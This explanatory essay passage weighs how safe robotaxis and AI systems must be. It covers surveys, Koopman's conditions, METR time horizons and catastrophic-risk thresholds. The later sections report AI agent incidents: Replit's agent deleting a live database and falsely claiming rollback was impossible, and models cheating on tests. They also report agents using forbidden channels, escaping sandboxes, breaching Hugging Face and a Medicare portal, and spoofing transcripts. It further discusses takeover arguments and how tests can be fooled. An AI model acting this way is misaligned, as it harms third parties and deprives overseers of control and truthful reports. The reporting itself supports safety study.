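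Nobody knows these chances. The Uber and Cruise crashes set back those two companies, but Waymo kept growing after both. So far a bad crash has mostly hurt the company responsible for it. That could change if one company ran most of the cars.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had worked on Google's driverless cars and was co-founder and president of Nuro, which develops autonomous vehicles. It said he had no influence on the report, which went through peer review.

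### What people say they would accept

Surveys suggest that most people want self-driving cars to be more than slightly safer than human drivers. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (*Risk Analysis*, 2019), Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people. Different respondents judged different levels of traffic risk, some for self-driving vehicles and others for human-driven ones. For each kind of vehicle, the researchers fitted a curve relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of that risk. They then compared the risks that equal shares of people accepted for the two kinds.

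Respondents would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, a 75% to 80% reduction in risk. Half hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the current one, a reduction of about 99%. If people judged Waymo by its reductions of 82% in injury crashes and 95% in serious ones, it would meet the lower standard but not the higher one.

British surveys used the legal standard as the comparison. In December 2024 the research company DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people whether they would use an automated vehicle, as Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports:

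| Compared with a careful and competent driver, the vehicle is | Would use it |
|---|---|
| slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| equally safe | 36.8% |
| slightly safer | 56.5% |
| much safer | about 75% |

A car that only just meets the standard in the British draft would therefore attract little more than a third of these people. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for widespread introduction was almost twice as high for cars that would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% as for cars that would leave them unchanged.

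Respondents also thought British roads were much safer than they are. On average they guessed that 11,402 people had been killed or seriously injured in 2023. The official figure was 29,711, and 92% of respondents guessed too low. A person who believed the average guess and wanted automated cars to be no more dangerous than that would in effect be asking for a 62% cut in deaths and serious injuries. Suraci suggests that telling people the true numbers could increase support for the cars. It might, but it could also lead people to demand safer roads and slower traffic.

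Workshops allow people to ask what the standard means before they judge it. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), which DG Cities carried out with two other firms, brought together 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most of the drivers thought most British drivers were already careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Participants accepted the standard only when it was clear that it meant driving better than the average driver. When they discussed possible crashes, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them, so they may expect far fewer crashes than the law allows. The participants were not a representative sample, and the report gives no percentages.

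All these answers concern hypothetical cars, and people may behave differently once they can book a cheap ride. The surveys of potential users also provide little information about people who only share the street with the cars. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analysed public comments to California's regulator about paid driverless rides in San Francisco. Earlier research had found that perceived risk has only a limited effect on whether people want to ride in such cars, but it seemed to matter a great deal to these bystanders. They described erratic driving, broken traffic rules and interference with emergency vehicles. People with complaints are more likely to write to a regulator, so the comments show what critics object to but not how many residents agree.

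### Risks people choose and risks others impose

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how safe is safe enough without surveying people. He calculated the deaths per hour of exposure from various activities and compared them with the benefits, assuming that society had roughly settled on acceptable levels of risk by trial and error. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power.

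People who choose a risk can weigh it against its benefits and stop taking it if it no longer seems worthwhile. A robotaxi passenger gets a ride and can take the bus next time, but a pedestrian gets no ride and can avoid the car only by staying off the street. Somebody else decides how much danger the pedestrian should face, and may profit from it, so the pedestrian can reasonably ask for more protection.

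Starr's factor of 1,000 is not a reliable guide to what the law should require, because people did not necessarily approve of past death rates. They may have had no alternative or not known the risk. The 92% of British respondents who underestimated road casualties can hardly have consented to the true number.

The distinction also can't fully explain why people want robotaxis to be safer than human drivers. Human drivers impose risks on pedestrians too, and when a safer machine replaces a dangerous driver, pedestrians are better off even though they chose neither. The distinction explains more when the risk moves from one group to another, as in Koopman's examples.

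### Ten thousand children

Koopman regards a positive risk balance as necessary but insufficient. He asks readers to imagine that all American cars become autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. Despite the 75% fall, Koopman expects the public would see only lawbreaking robotaxis that kill schoolchildren, and he thinks they would have good reason.

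The 10,000 deaths are an extreme example of a risk hot spot. The incidents in a hot spot may share a cause, such as failing to recognise roadworks, or a kind of victim, such as pedestrians. They can form a hot spot even if no one has been hurt yet. The industry already uses this idea when it points out that computers don't drive drunk, because drunk driving is a hot spot for human drivers.

In another of his examples, robotaxi passengers never die but the risk to pedestrians triples. The United States had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, so about 22,600 people would die each year, still little more than half of today's total for all road users. Robotaxis would make the people who could afford them safer while killing more pedestrians.

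The thought experiment is good evidence that people care about more than the total number of deaths. It doesn't prove that rejecting the cars would be right, because another 30,000 people would then die each year, and they matter as much as the children even though nobody could identify them. Koopman stresses that he doesn't expect anything so extreme to happen. In practice, repairing the cars would also be better than either accepting or banning them. Since all 10,000 deaths have the same cause, a single repair could prevent most of them, so engineers should look for hot spots even if they care only about the total. But a repair may not fix the problem, as Waymo found, and then regulators have to decide what the cars may do while the engineers try again.

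Koopman's solution is to stop optimising a single number. Following the economist Herbert Simon, he recommends "satisficing", which means setting a threshold for each requirement and accepting any design that meets them all. A very low death rate can't then make up for running red lights. His conditions overlap a good deal with the British framework:

| Koopman's condition | Closest British provision |
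|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | The Act's aim of safer roads overall |
| Avoids crashes as well as a competent commercial driver | Principle on responding to hazards early |
| No substantial increase in risk for any group | Principle against a "disproportionate" increase for any group |
| No unresolved defect that would justify a recall | Vehicle approval and monitoring in use |
| Obeys road rules unless there is a good reason not to | Principle on traffic law |
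| No behaviour that could cost a person their licence | Sanctions after authorisation |
| Meets industry safety and security standards | Vehicle approval |
| Does not make transport as a whole more dangerous | None in the draft principles |

The condition about avoiding crashes would cover whether the car in Santa Monica should have slowed down before the child appeared, which Waymo's attentive-driver model left out. The last condition is the most demanding. If cars are 10% safer per mile but people drive 12% more because rides are cheap, deaths rise slightly. A reader commenting on Koopman's essay replied that extra trips also have value, and that society would not accept a 40 mph limit on motorways just because it saved lives. This is a fair objection to counting only deaths, at least when the people who take the extra trips also bear the extra risk.

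### What the conditions could cost

The reply to such demands is that anything that slows automation harms the people who die in the meantime. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes this as perhaps the strongest argument against research on the ethics of these cars. Several conditions together can slow automation considerably. If a company has a 90% chance of meeting each of Koopman's eight conditions by a given date, and the chances are independent, it has only a 43% chance of meeting them all by then.

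The same work answers that a lower total may still be wrong if it comes at the expense of one group, such as when fewer people die in vehicles but more cyclists are killed. It adds that the public has to trust the cars before they can save many lives. Waymo does not appear to have shifted risk onto pedestrians and cyclists, since its injury crashes with them have fallen by about as much as the rest. So the condition about risk transfer would not have delayed Waymo, though it might delay another company.

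A regulator can also impose conditions without stopping a whole fleet, by keeping cars away from the places where they fail. Waymo's fleet drives about 208 million miles a year at its current rate. Human drivers would cause about two deaths over that distance, so even a perfect fleet of that size would directly save about two lives a year and prevent perhaps 40 crashes with serious injuries. Excluding the cars from some roads for a few months would forgo a fraction of that benefit.

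A delay leads to far more deaths if it holds back the growth of the technology. In the simplified model, each year of delay to the start of the whole process leads to about 27,000 more deaths by 2070, unless the extra year makes the cars safer or people more willing to use them. Koopman's conditions are therefore easiest to defend when a company can meet them while its fleet is still small. He says there is no reason to hold back a car that passes every threshold, and he does not want to wait for perfection.

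Britain has no such fleet to restrict, so a stricter standard there would postpone all of the benefit. The department cites an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Waymo. If driverless cars did 1% of British driving and reduced deaths and serious injuries by the same proportion, about 250 fewer people a year would be killed or badly hurt. American results may not carry over to British roads, but the figure gives some idea of how much harm a year's delay could allow. If such a fleet prevented 250 casualties a year but injured ten more cyclists than human drivers would have, the transport secretary would have to decide whether that increase was "disproportionate", which the draft does not define.

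## AI agents on live computer systems: errors that multiply over many steps

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and software. It can do much of what a person can do with a keyboard, whereas a driverless car can only steer, brake and accelerate, and a regulator can keep the car off roads where it fails. Somebody gives the agent a goal, such as repairing a program or finding out what a government spends on medicine. A language model, a learned system that produces text, then writes a command. Ordinary software runs the command on a real computer and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next command. This loop may repeat hundreds of times before the model reports that it has finished.

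Each step builds on the earlier ones, so an agent that misreads a file at step 10 may spoil everything it does afterwards.

### How small errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability s, and no step affects the chances of another, the probability that all n steps succeed is

**P(all succeed) = sⁿ**

| Chance that a step succeeds | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
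| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will get through 100 of them without an error only 37% of the time.

Many errors don't ruin the task, however. A program with a typing mistake usually stops with an error message, and the agent can correct the mistake in the next step. Suppose the agent catches nine errors in ten before they do damage. Uncorrected errors then occur in 0.1% of steps instead of 1%, which raises s from 99% to 99.9% and the chance of finishing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. A model that made a tenth as many errors and caught none would do equally well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes agents' progress on longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

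### What METR's time horizons measure

That paper came from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, and introduced a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length means the time a human expert needs, which is usually much longer than the agent takes.

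METR pays experts to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has the agent attempt each task several times. It then fits a curve to the results:

**chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]**

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the curve falls to 80%.

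In March 2026 METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon works out at about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth as long. A constant error rate per step can't explain this gap, because under the formula sⁿ the 80% horizon is always ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. Here that would be nearly four hours.

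One reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the last group. Another reason is that Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. When METR's analyst counted all of the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 80% horizon rose to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell to nine hours. The headline figure fell even though the results improved, which shows how much it depends on the shape of the curve.

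In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* puts that version's 50% horizon above 16 hours and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, and suggests that the version Anthropic launched in April was probably better. Progress has been faster than many people expected. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that the best 80% horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and Mythos Preview had doubled it before the survey closed.

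METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Its set has about 230 tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. Without the tasks that METR has made public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to just over seven.

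In June METR (2026) ran into another problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same basic setup, and the result depends almost entirely on how the cheating counts:

| How METR counts attempts to cheat | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
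|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions.

### Whether half right is good enough

Gary Marcus has objected that a 50% success rate is little evidence of reliable performance. Few people would give an important job to someone who fails at it half the time. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors accepts much of this. In a note for METR (2026), he wrote that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate shorter tasks to an AI. He thinks an agent may need to succeed at least 98% of the time to be worth using when reliability is critical and the result is hard to check.

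Nobody knows how long a task current agents can complete that reliably. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 would put its 98% horizon at about one minute, but the same formula gives about eight minutes with the changed results for easy tasks. The METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks of each length. RAND's formula also gives 300 as the number of successes without a failure needed to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%.

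The reply to Marcus is that a draft doesn't have to be reliable if somebody can check it. Let w be the time a person needs to do a job, c the time to check the agent's version, and p the chance that it is right. If the person redoes every failed job, the average time is

**c + (1 − p) × w**

Using the agent saves time on average whenever c is less than p × w, where c is the time needed to check its work, p is its success rate and w is the time the work takes without it. With a 50% success rate, checking must take less than half as long as doing the work. A four-hour job that takes half an hour to check would then take two and a half hours on average.

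This is a good answer for code that an engineer reads before using. It is weaker when mistakes are hard to spot. If the engineer misses one bad draft in ten, 5% of the jobs will be wrong. The METR author adds that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each rescue may take longer. The answer doesn't work at all if the agent changes a live system directly, because the changes take effect before anybody checks them.

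### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs programs. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

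Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. The agent answered that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin then reported that the rollback had worked. Accounts of the recovery differ slightly. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, and SFist (2025) reported that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup.

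The false answer could have done more harm than the deletion. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's own documentation, a rollback covered database changes. Had Lemkin believed the agent and started again from nothing, he would have permanently lost data that could be recovered. Cruise's robotaxi similarly relied on its own mistaken reading of the collision. People should therefore check an agent's account of its own mistake against something the agent did not write, such as the documentation or the system's records.

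Replit's rollback discards every change made after the saved point, including the user's own edits. Lemkin lost time and some of his confidence in the service. He asked how anybody could use it for a live business if it ignored orders and deleted databases.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. An agent working on a development database can delete only that database, so the separation makes its errors less severe, though no less frequent.

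A few days later, Vanlightly, a software engineer who writes about such failures, came across a case similar to Replit's, in which Google's Gemini command-line agent had deleted a user's files while the user was trying it out.

### The Hugging Face breach

Lemkin's agent made a destructive mistake on a system it was supposed to be working on. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company where developers share AI models and data.

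OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models under reduced safeguards. The agents communicated through channels they were not allowed to use, gained internet access and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's summary said an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, according to the blogger Dubach, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

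Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the report's other totals as more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents that took part in the attack.

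The agents seem to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked. Greenblatt (2026) writes that they took less than four hours to develop a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. This resembles the cheating that METR had found in GPT-5.6 Sol a few weeks earlier, but it affected a company that had nothing to do with the test.

Communication between agents can also make more of them fail. Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out. There is a 70% chance that at least one gets out, but the average number is 1.2. If the agents can share what they find, one discovery is enough for all of them to get out. Waymo's cars failed together because they ran the same software, while agents that exchange messages can also fail together because one copies another.

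Greater reliability doesn't protect against this kind of failure and may make it worse. An intrusion takes many steps too, so an agent that makes fewer errors per step is more likely to complete one.

The investigation was more independent than the lawyers' report on Cruise, and according to the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted. But the researchers had only six days for 70,000 messages, and they depended on records that the agents had tried to alter. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

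OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and then disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

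### An intrusion that nobody noticed

The breach led OpenAI to search its records for similar behaviour, and it found an earlier case. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The portal had refused some of its requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

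Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages. Together with the press reports, it allows a comparison with the Hugging Face case:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Somebody noticed | Hugging Face, by 13 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| The victim learned that the agents were OpenAI's | by 21 July | 11 September |
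| The public learned it | 21 July | 24 September |

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident internally by 12 August but took another 29 days to tell anybody in Australia. It then emailed an address for security tips from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. Both sides were slow, but OpenAI's delay was longer and harder to excuse, because anybody else who found the flaw in the portal could still exploit it.

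OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything. The agent did read aggregate health statistics, internal file names and parts of the portal's program files and settings, and it created a small test file on the server. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", but Albanese found the incident unacceptable and said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had not detected it, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

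The long delay also weakens some of the reassurance in METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR thought it a good sign that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, since this suggested that the company would also catch something worse. But the agent had broken into the Medicare portal a week before the report appeared, and nobody knew. However, METR was referring to agents that OpenAI's staff use for their work. OpenAI found the Medicare case by searching billions of test and training runs, which its monitoring may have covered less well. In a billion runs, even behaviour that occurs once in a million will happen about a thousand times.

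### What a backup can't restore

Security engineers distinguish between keeping data available, keeping it correct and keeping it confidential. Backups help with the first two. They can restore a deleted database or replace an altered program with a clean copy, but changes made after the last backup are lost. A company that backs up every night can lose up to a day's work.

A backup can't make disclosed data secret again, and a patient can't change a medical history the way they could change a stolen password. The party that holds the data can delete its copies, and OpenAI has more reason to do so than a thief would, but the patient can't verify the deletion. In 2022, a breach at the insurer Medibank exposed the personal and health-claims data of about 9.7 million current and former customers. If an agent got into a system like that, backups wouldn't help the people whose data was disclosed.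 The Medicare case was minor because the portal held mostly aggregate statistics, not because anybody stopped the agent.

This suggests treating an agent's steps differently according to whether they can be undone. If only five steps in 1,000 can't be undone, a person can approve those five and let the agent carry out the rest. The San Diego nurses responded to nearly all their sepsis alerts when there were few of them, and an engineer approving five commands will probably read them more carefully than one approving 1,000. But the agent can't be left to decide which steps are reversible, since Replit's agent got that wrong. Separate software has to enforce the limits and withstand an agent that looks for a way around them. Agents got past the limits in both OpenAI's test environment and the Medicare portal. Some researchers argue that a much more capable system could cause damage that nobody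 could repair.

### The training pauses of 2026

Agents can cause incidents long before a company releases them, because they are trained and tested on computers that may be connected to outside systems. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and scoring software rewards success. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. At the end of August it said that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

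On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. A few days later Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests.

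Cruise's managers faced a similar choice the day after their crash and kept the robotaxis running. A pause in training is easier to justify than a suspended taxi service because it takes nothing away from existing customers, but it delays the next model while competitors may carry on. The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI's largest run could restart, so whatever the company changed in August didn't prevent another escape. One incident isn't enough to tell whether escapes had become rarer.

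## Catastrophic failure of advanced AI: what probability could be accepted

A catastrophic failure is one so large that society could not recover from it, or not for a very long time. People could learn from the earlier failures of data-driven systems, from flu forecasts to robotaxis. After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI could likewise stop the training run, look for the fault and start again later. If an AI system killed everybody, nobody would be left to investigate the failure or correct the system.

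No AI system has caused such a catastrophe, and researchers disagree about whether one could. Anyone setting a limit on the risk therefore has to work with a probability that nobody has measured.

### Why the first critical attempt matters

The best-known argument that advanced AI differs in kind from cars comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, and alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match what people want. A commenter copied the relevant part of the book's online supplement into the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post on LessWrong. The argument goes roughly like this:

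1. If companies keep making AI more capable, there will come a time when a system, or a group of systems, could kill everybody if it tried. Yudkowsky and Soares call the period up to then "Before" and the period from then on "After".
2. Before, engineers can watch an AI misbehave, survive and correct it. After, one such failure is final.
3. Engineers therefore have to do their testing Before, on systems that have no realistic chance of taking over and can tell that they have none.
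4. A system that does have the chance is in a different situation, so its predecessors' good behaviour may not carry over.
5. A well-tested theory of how an AI's reasoning changes as it grows more capable could bridge the gap, but nobody has one. Untested theories about complicated systems often fail in new conditions.
6. The first attempt will therefore probably fail, and nobody will get a second.

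Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse real power over a country. Bob may behave well in the town only because people are watching and can still refuse him the job.

They accept that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as with some space probes, but only when the engineers understand their work very well. Yudkowsky's pessimism comes from the lack of retries. In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he considered none of the difficulties impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

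The argument resembles the problem of rare situations in driving, since we can't have data on how an AI behaves once it is able to take over. But this only shows that the tests might mislead. One commenter pointed out that a machine built in America usually still works in Australia. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's claim that it is more than 98% likely. Lawfare's review of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considered it still unsettled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

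### Whether weaker systems give enough warning

An alignment researcher replied to the Bob comparison that there will be many Bobs, because companies release a series of models, each somewhat more capable and given more responsibility than the last. One might do an intern's work, and a later one a manager's. If these models tended to pursue secret goals, the researcher would expect increasingly large failures long before any model could kill everybody. People might still ignore the warnings, but they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

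A catastrophe would come without warning only if a model sought power above all, identified with its successors and waited for one of them to act, while hiding this perfectly and still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher finds that very unlikely, but accepts that AI could eventually cause extinction if all the models running the economy turned malicious at once. So the disagreement is about whether evidence from weaker systems applies to stronger ones, and much less about how powerful AI could become.

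Passing a safety test is stronger evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would be unlikely to pass. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a safe model always passes. If a dangerous one passes 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 83% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)). If a dangerous model detects the test and passes 90% of the time, the probability rises only to 53%. Repeating the test adds little evidence if the model detects it every time.

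Other commenters similarly argued that engineers can use each failure to improve their monitoring, but can't find out whether the improved monitoring works against a model capable of taking over until such a model exists. One warned that a falling failure rate isn't necessarily progress, because training a model not to show the misbehaviour engineers can detect may leave only misbehaviour they can't detect.

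The agent incidents of 2026 support parts of both positions. The failures were serious, visible and survivable, as the alignment researcher would expect, and the agents showed little of the patience that a hidden plan would need. But OpenAI missed early warning signs, and its August pause did not prevent another escape. The record also includes only agents that were caught, so a patient system would not appear in it.

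One commenter proposed that before companies develop more advanced AI, they should bring failures close to zero on tasks that current models can already do, and ensure that the models never delete a whole codebase. Meeting this standard would not prove that a superintelligence is safe, but a company that can't meet it has little basis for promising to meet a harder one.

### The case for resilience and slow adoption

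In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the earlier premise that a sufficiently capable AI will be in a position to kill everybody. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without taking control of it, and distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning how much it can affect the world. Yudkowsky and Soares expect great capability to bring power with it, so they think safety depends on the system's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep even very capable systems from gaining that much power. The essay's diagram of these two views shows what dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, considers the heart of the disagreement.

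They are optimistic partly because AI takes time to spread. A company has to turn a new AI method into products, and other organisations then have to change how they work. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, summarises the essay as arguing that much more of this must happen before AI could pose a catastrophic risk, and that buying more chips can't speed it up. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades. On preparing for catastrophic risks, he writes that "we have work to do but we're on track".

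dkalish objects that profits and competition between the United States and China could remove many of the obstacles. Slow adoption also gives less protection against an AI that takes access nobody gave it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to wait for the company to become a customer.

But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety does not rest only on slow adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they separate their argument about jobs, which depends on how fast AI spreads, from their argument for resilience. Resilience means spreading defences through society so that an attack does limited damage whichever system carries it out. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI in a few hands and fails if that one barrier fails. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*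 adds that resilience does not require good predictions, because it is meant to help institutions react to effects they can't foresee.

Hugging Face's response in July was an example of resilience, because the company cut the agents off without knowing whose they were. Offline backups and fast detection reduce the harm from many kinds of attack, including attacks by people, so they are worth having whoever is right about superintelligence. People disagree about whether these measures would be enough against an opponent much cleverer than the defenders, and July's agents were not such an opponent.

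Narayanan and Kapoor did not try to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Their policy does not require an estimate, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a particular system may want one.

### From the first atomic bomb to nuclear plants

During the Second World War, physicists on the American atomic-bomb project asked whether an explosion could set off a nuclear reaction in the air or the sea and destroy all life. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later discussed this with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to her 1959 article, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower. Some later accounts, including Horgan's addendum in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, give one in three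 million, which is nine times smaller.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to make a similar calculation. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. He and three students defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He estimated it at 90%, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He hopes an estimate shared by several companies would persuade governments to agree on safety rules.

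The comparison with Compton is weak because the physicists could calculate their risk. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that the probability had ever been about three in a million and said ignition was impossible. A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists explained that heated air would always lose more energy through radiation than the reactions could produce. The physicists knew the mechanism and could calculate both the energy produced and the energy lost. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* notes that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction.

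AI Impacts also describes a dispute over a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. In 1999 physicists examined whether it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could destroy the Earth. Dar and colleagues calculated from the observed frequency of supernovae that the chance of such a disaster was at most two in 100 million, and called this a safe and stringent bound. The physicist Adrian Kent replied that the bound still implied 120 expected deaths over ten years, and that nobody would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. He proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion a year, based on safety limits for radiation.

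For powerful AI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his limit might be as high as 2%, if in return we would learn the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. The differences are enormous:

| Figure | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, for powerful AI | 2% | 160 million |
| Compton, for the atomic bomb | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
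| Dar and colleagues, for the collider | 2 in 100 million | 160 |
| Kent, for the collider | 1 in a quadrillion a year | 0.000008 a year |

Other industries have set limits for less extreme accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how companies and regulators could adapt these limits for AI. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. For example, it could limit how much an AI system raises the chance of a cyberattack that costs a certain amount.

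British nuclear regulators use two such thresholds. A plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public a yearly chance of death above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million. In between, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

Many regulators have separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and these vary far more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

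We could extend these limits to extinction by allowing the same number of expected deaths a year. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, 8 million times as many as 1,000, so the limit would have to be 8 million times lower. The British limit becomes about one in 8 trillion a year, and the Swiss limit about one in 800 quadrillion. Kent's figure of one in a quadrillion lies between them.

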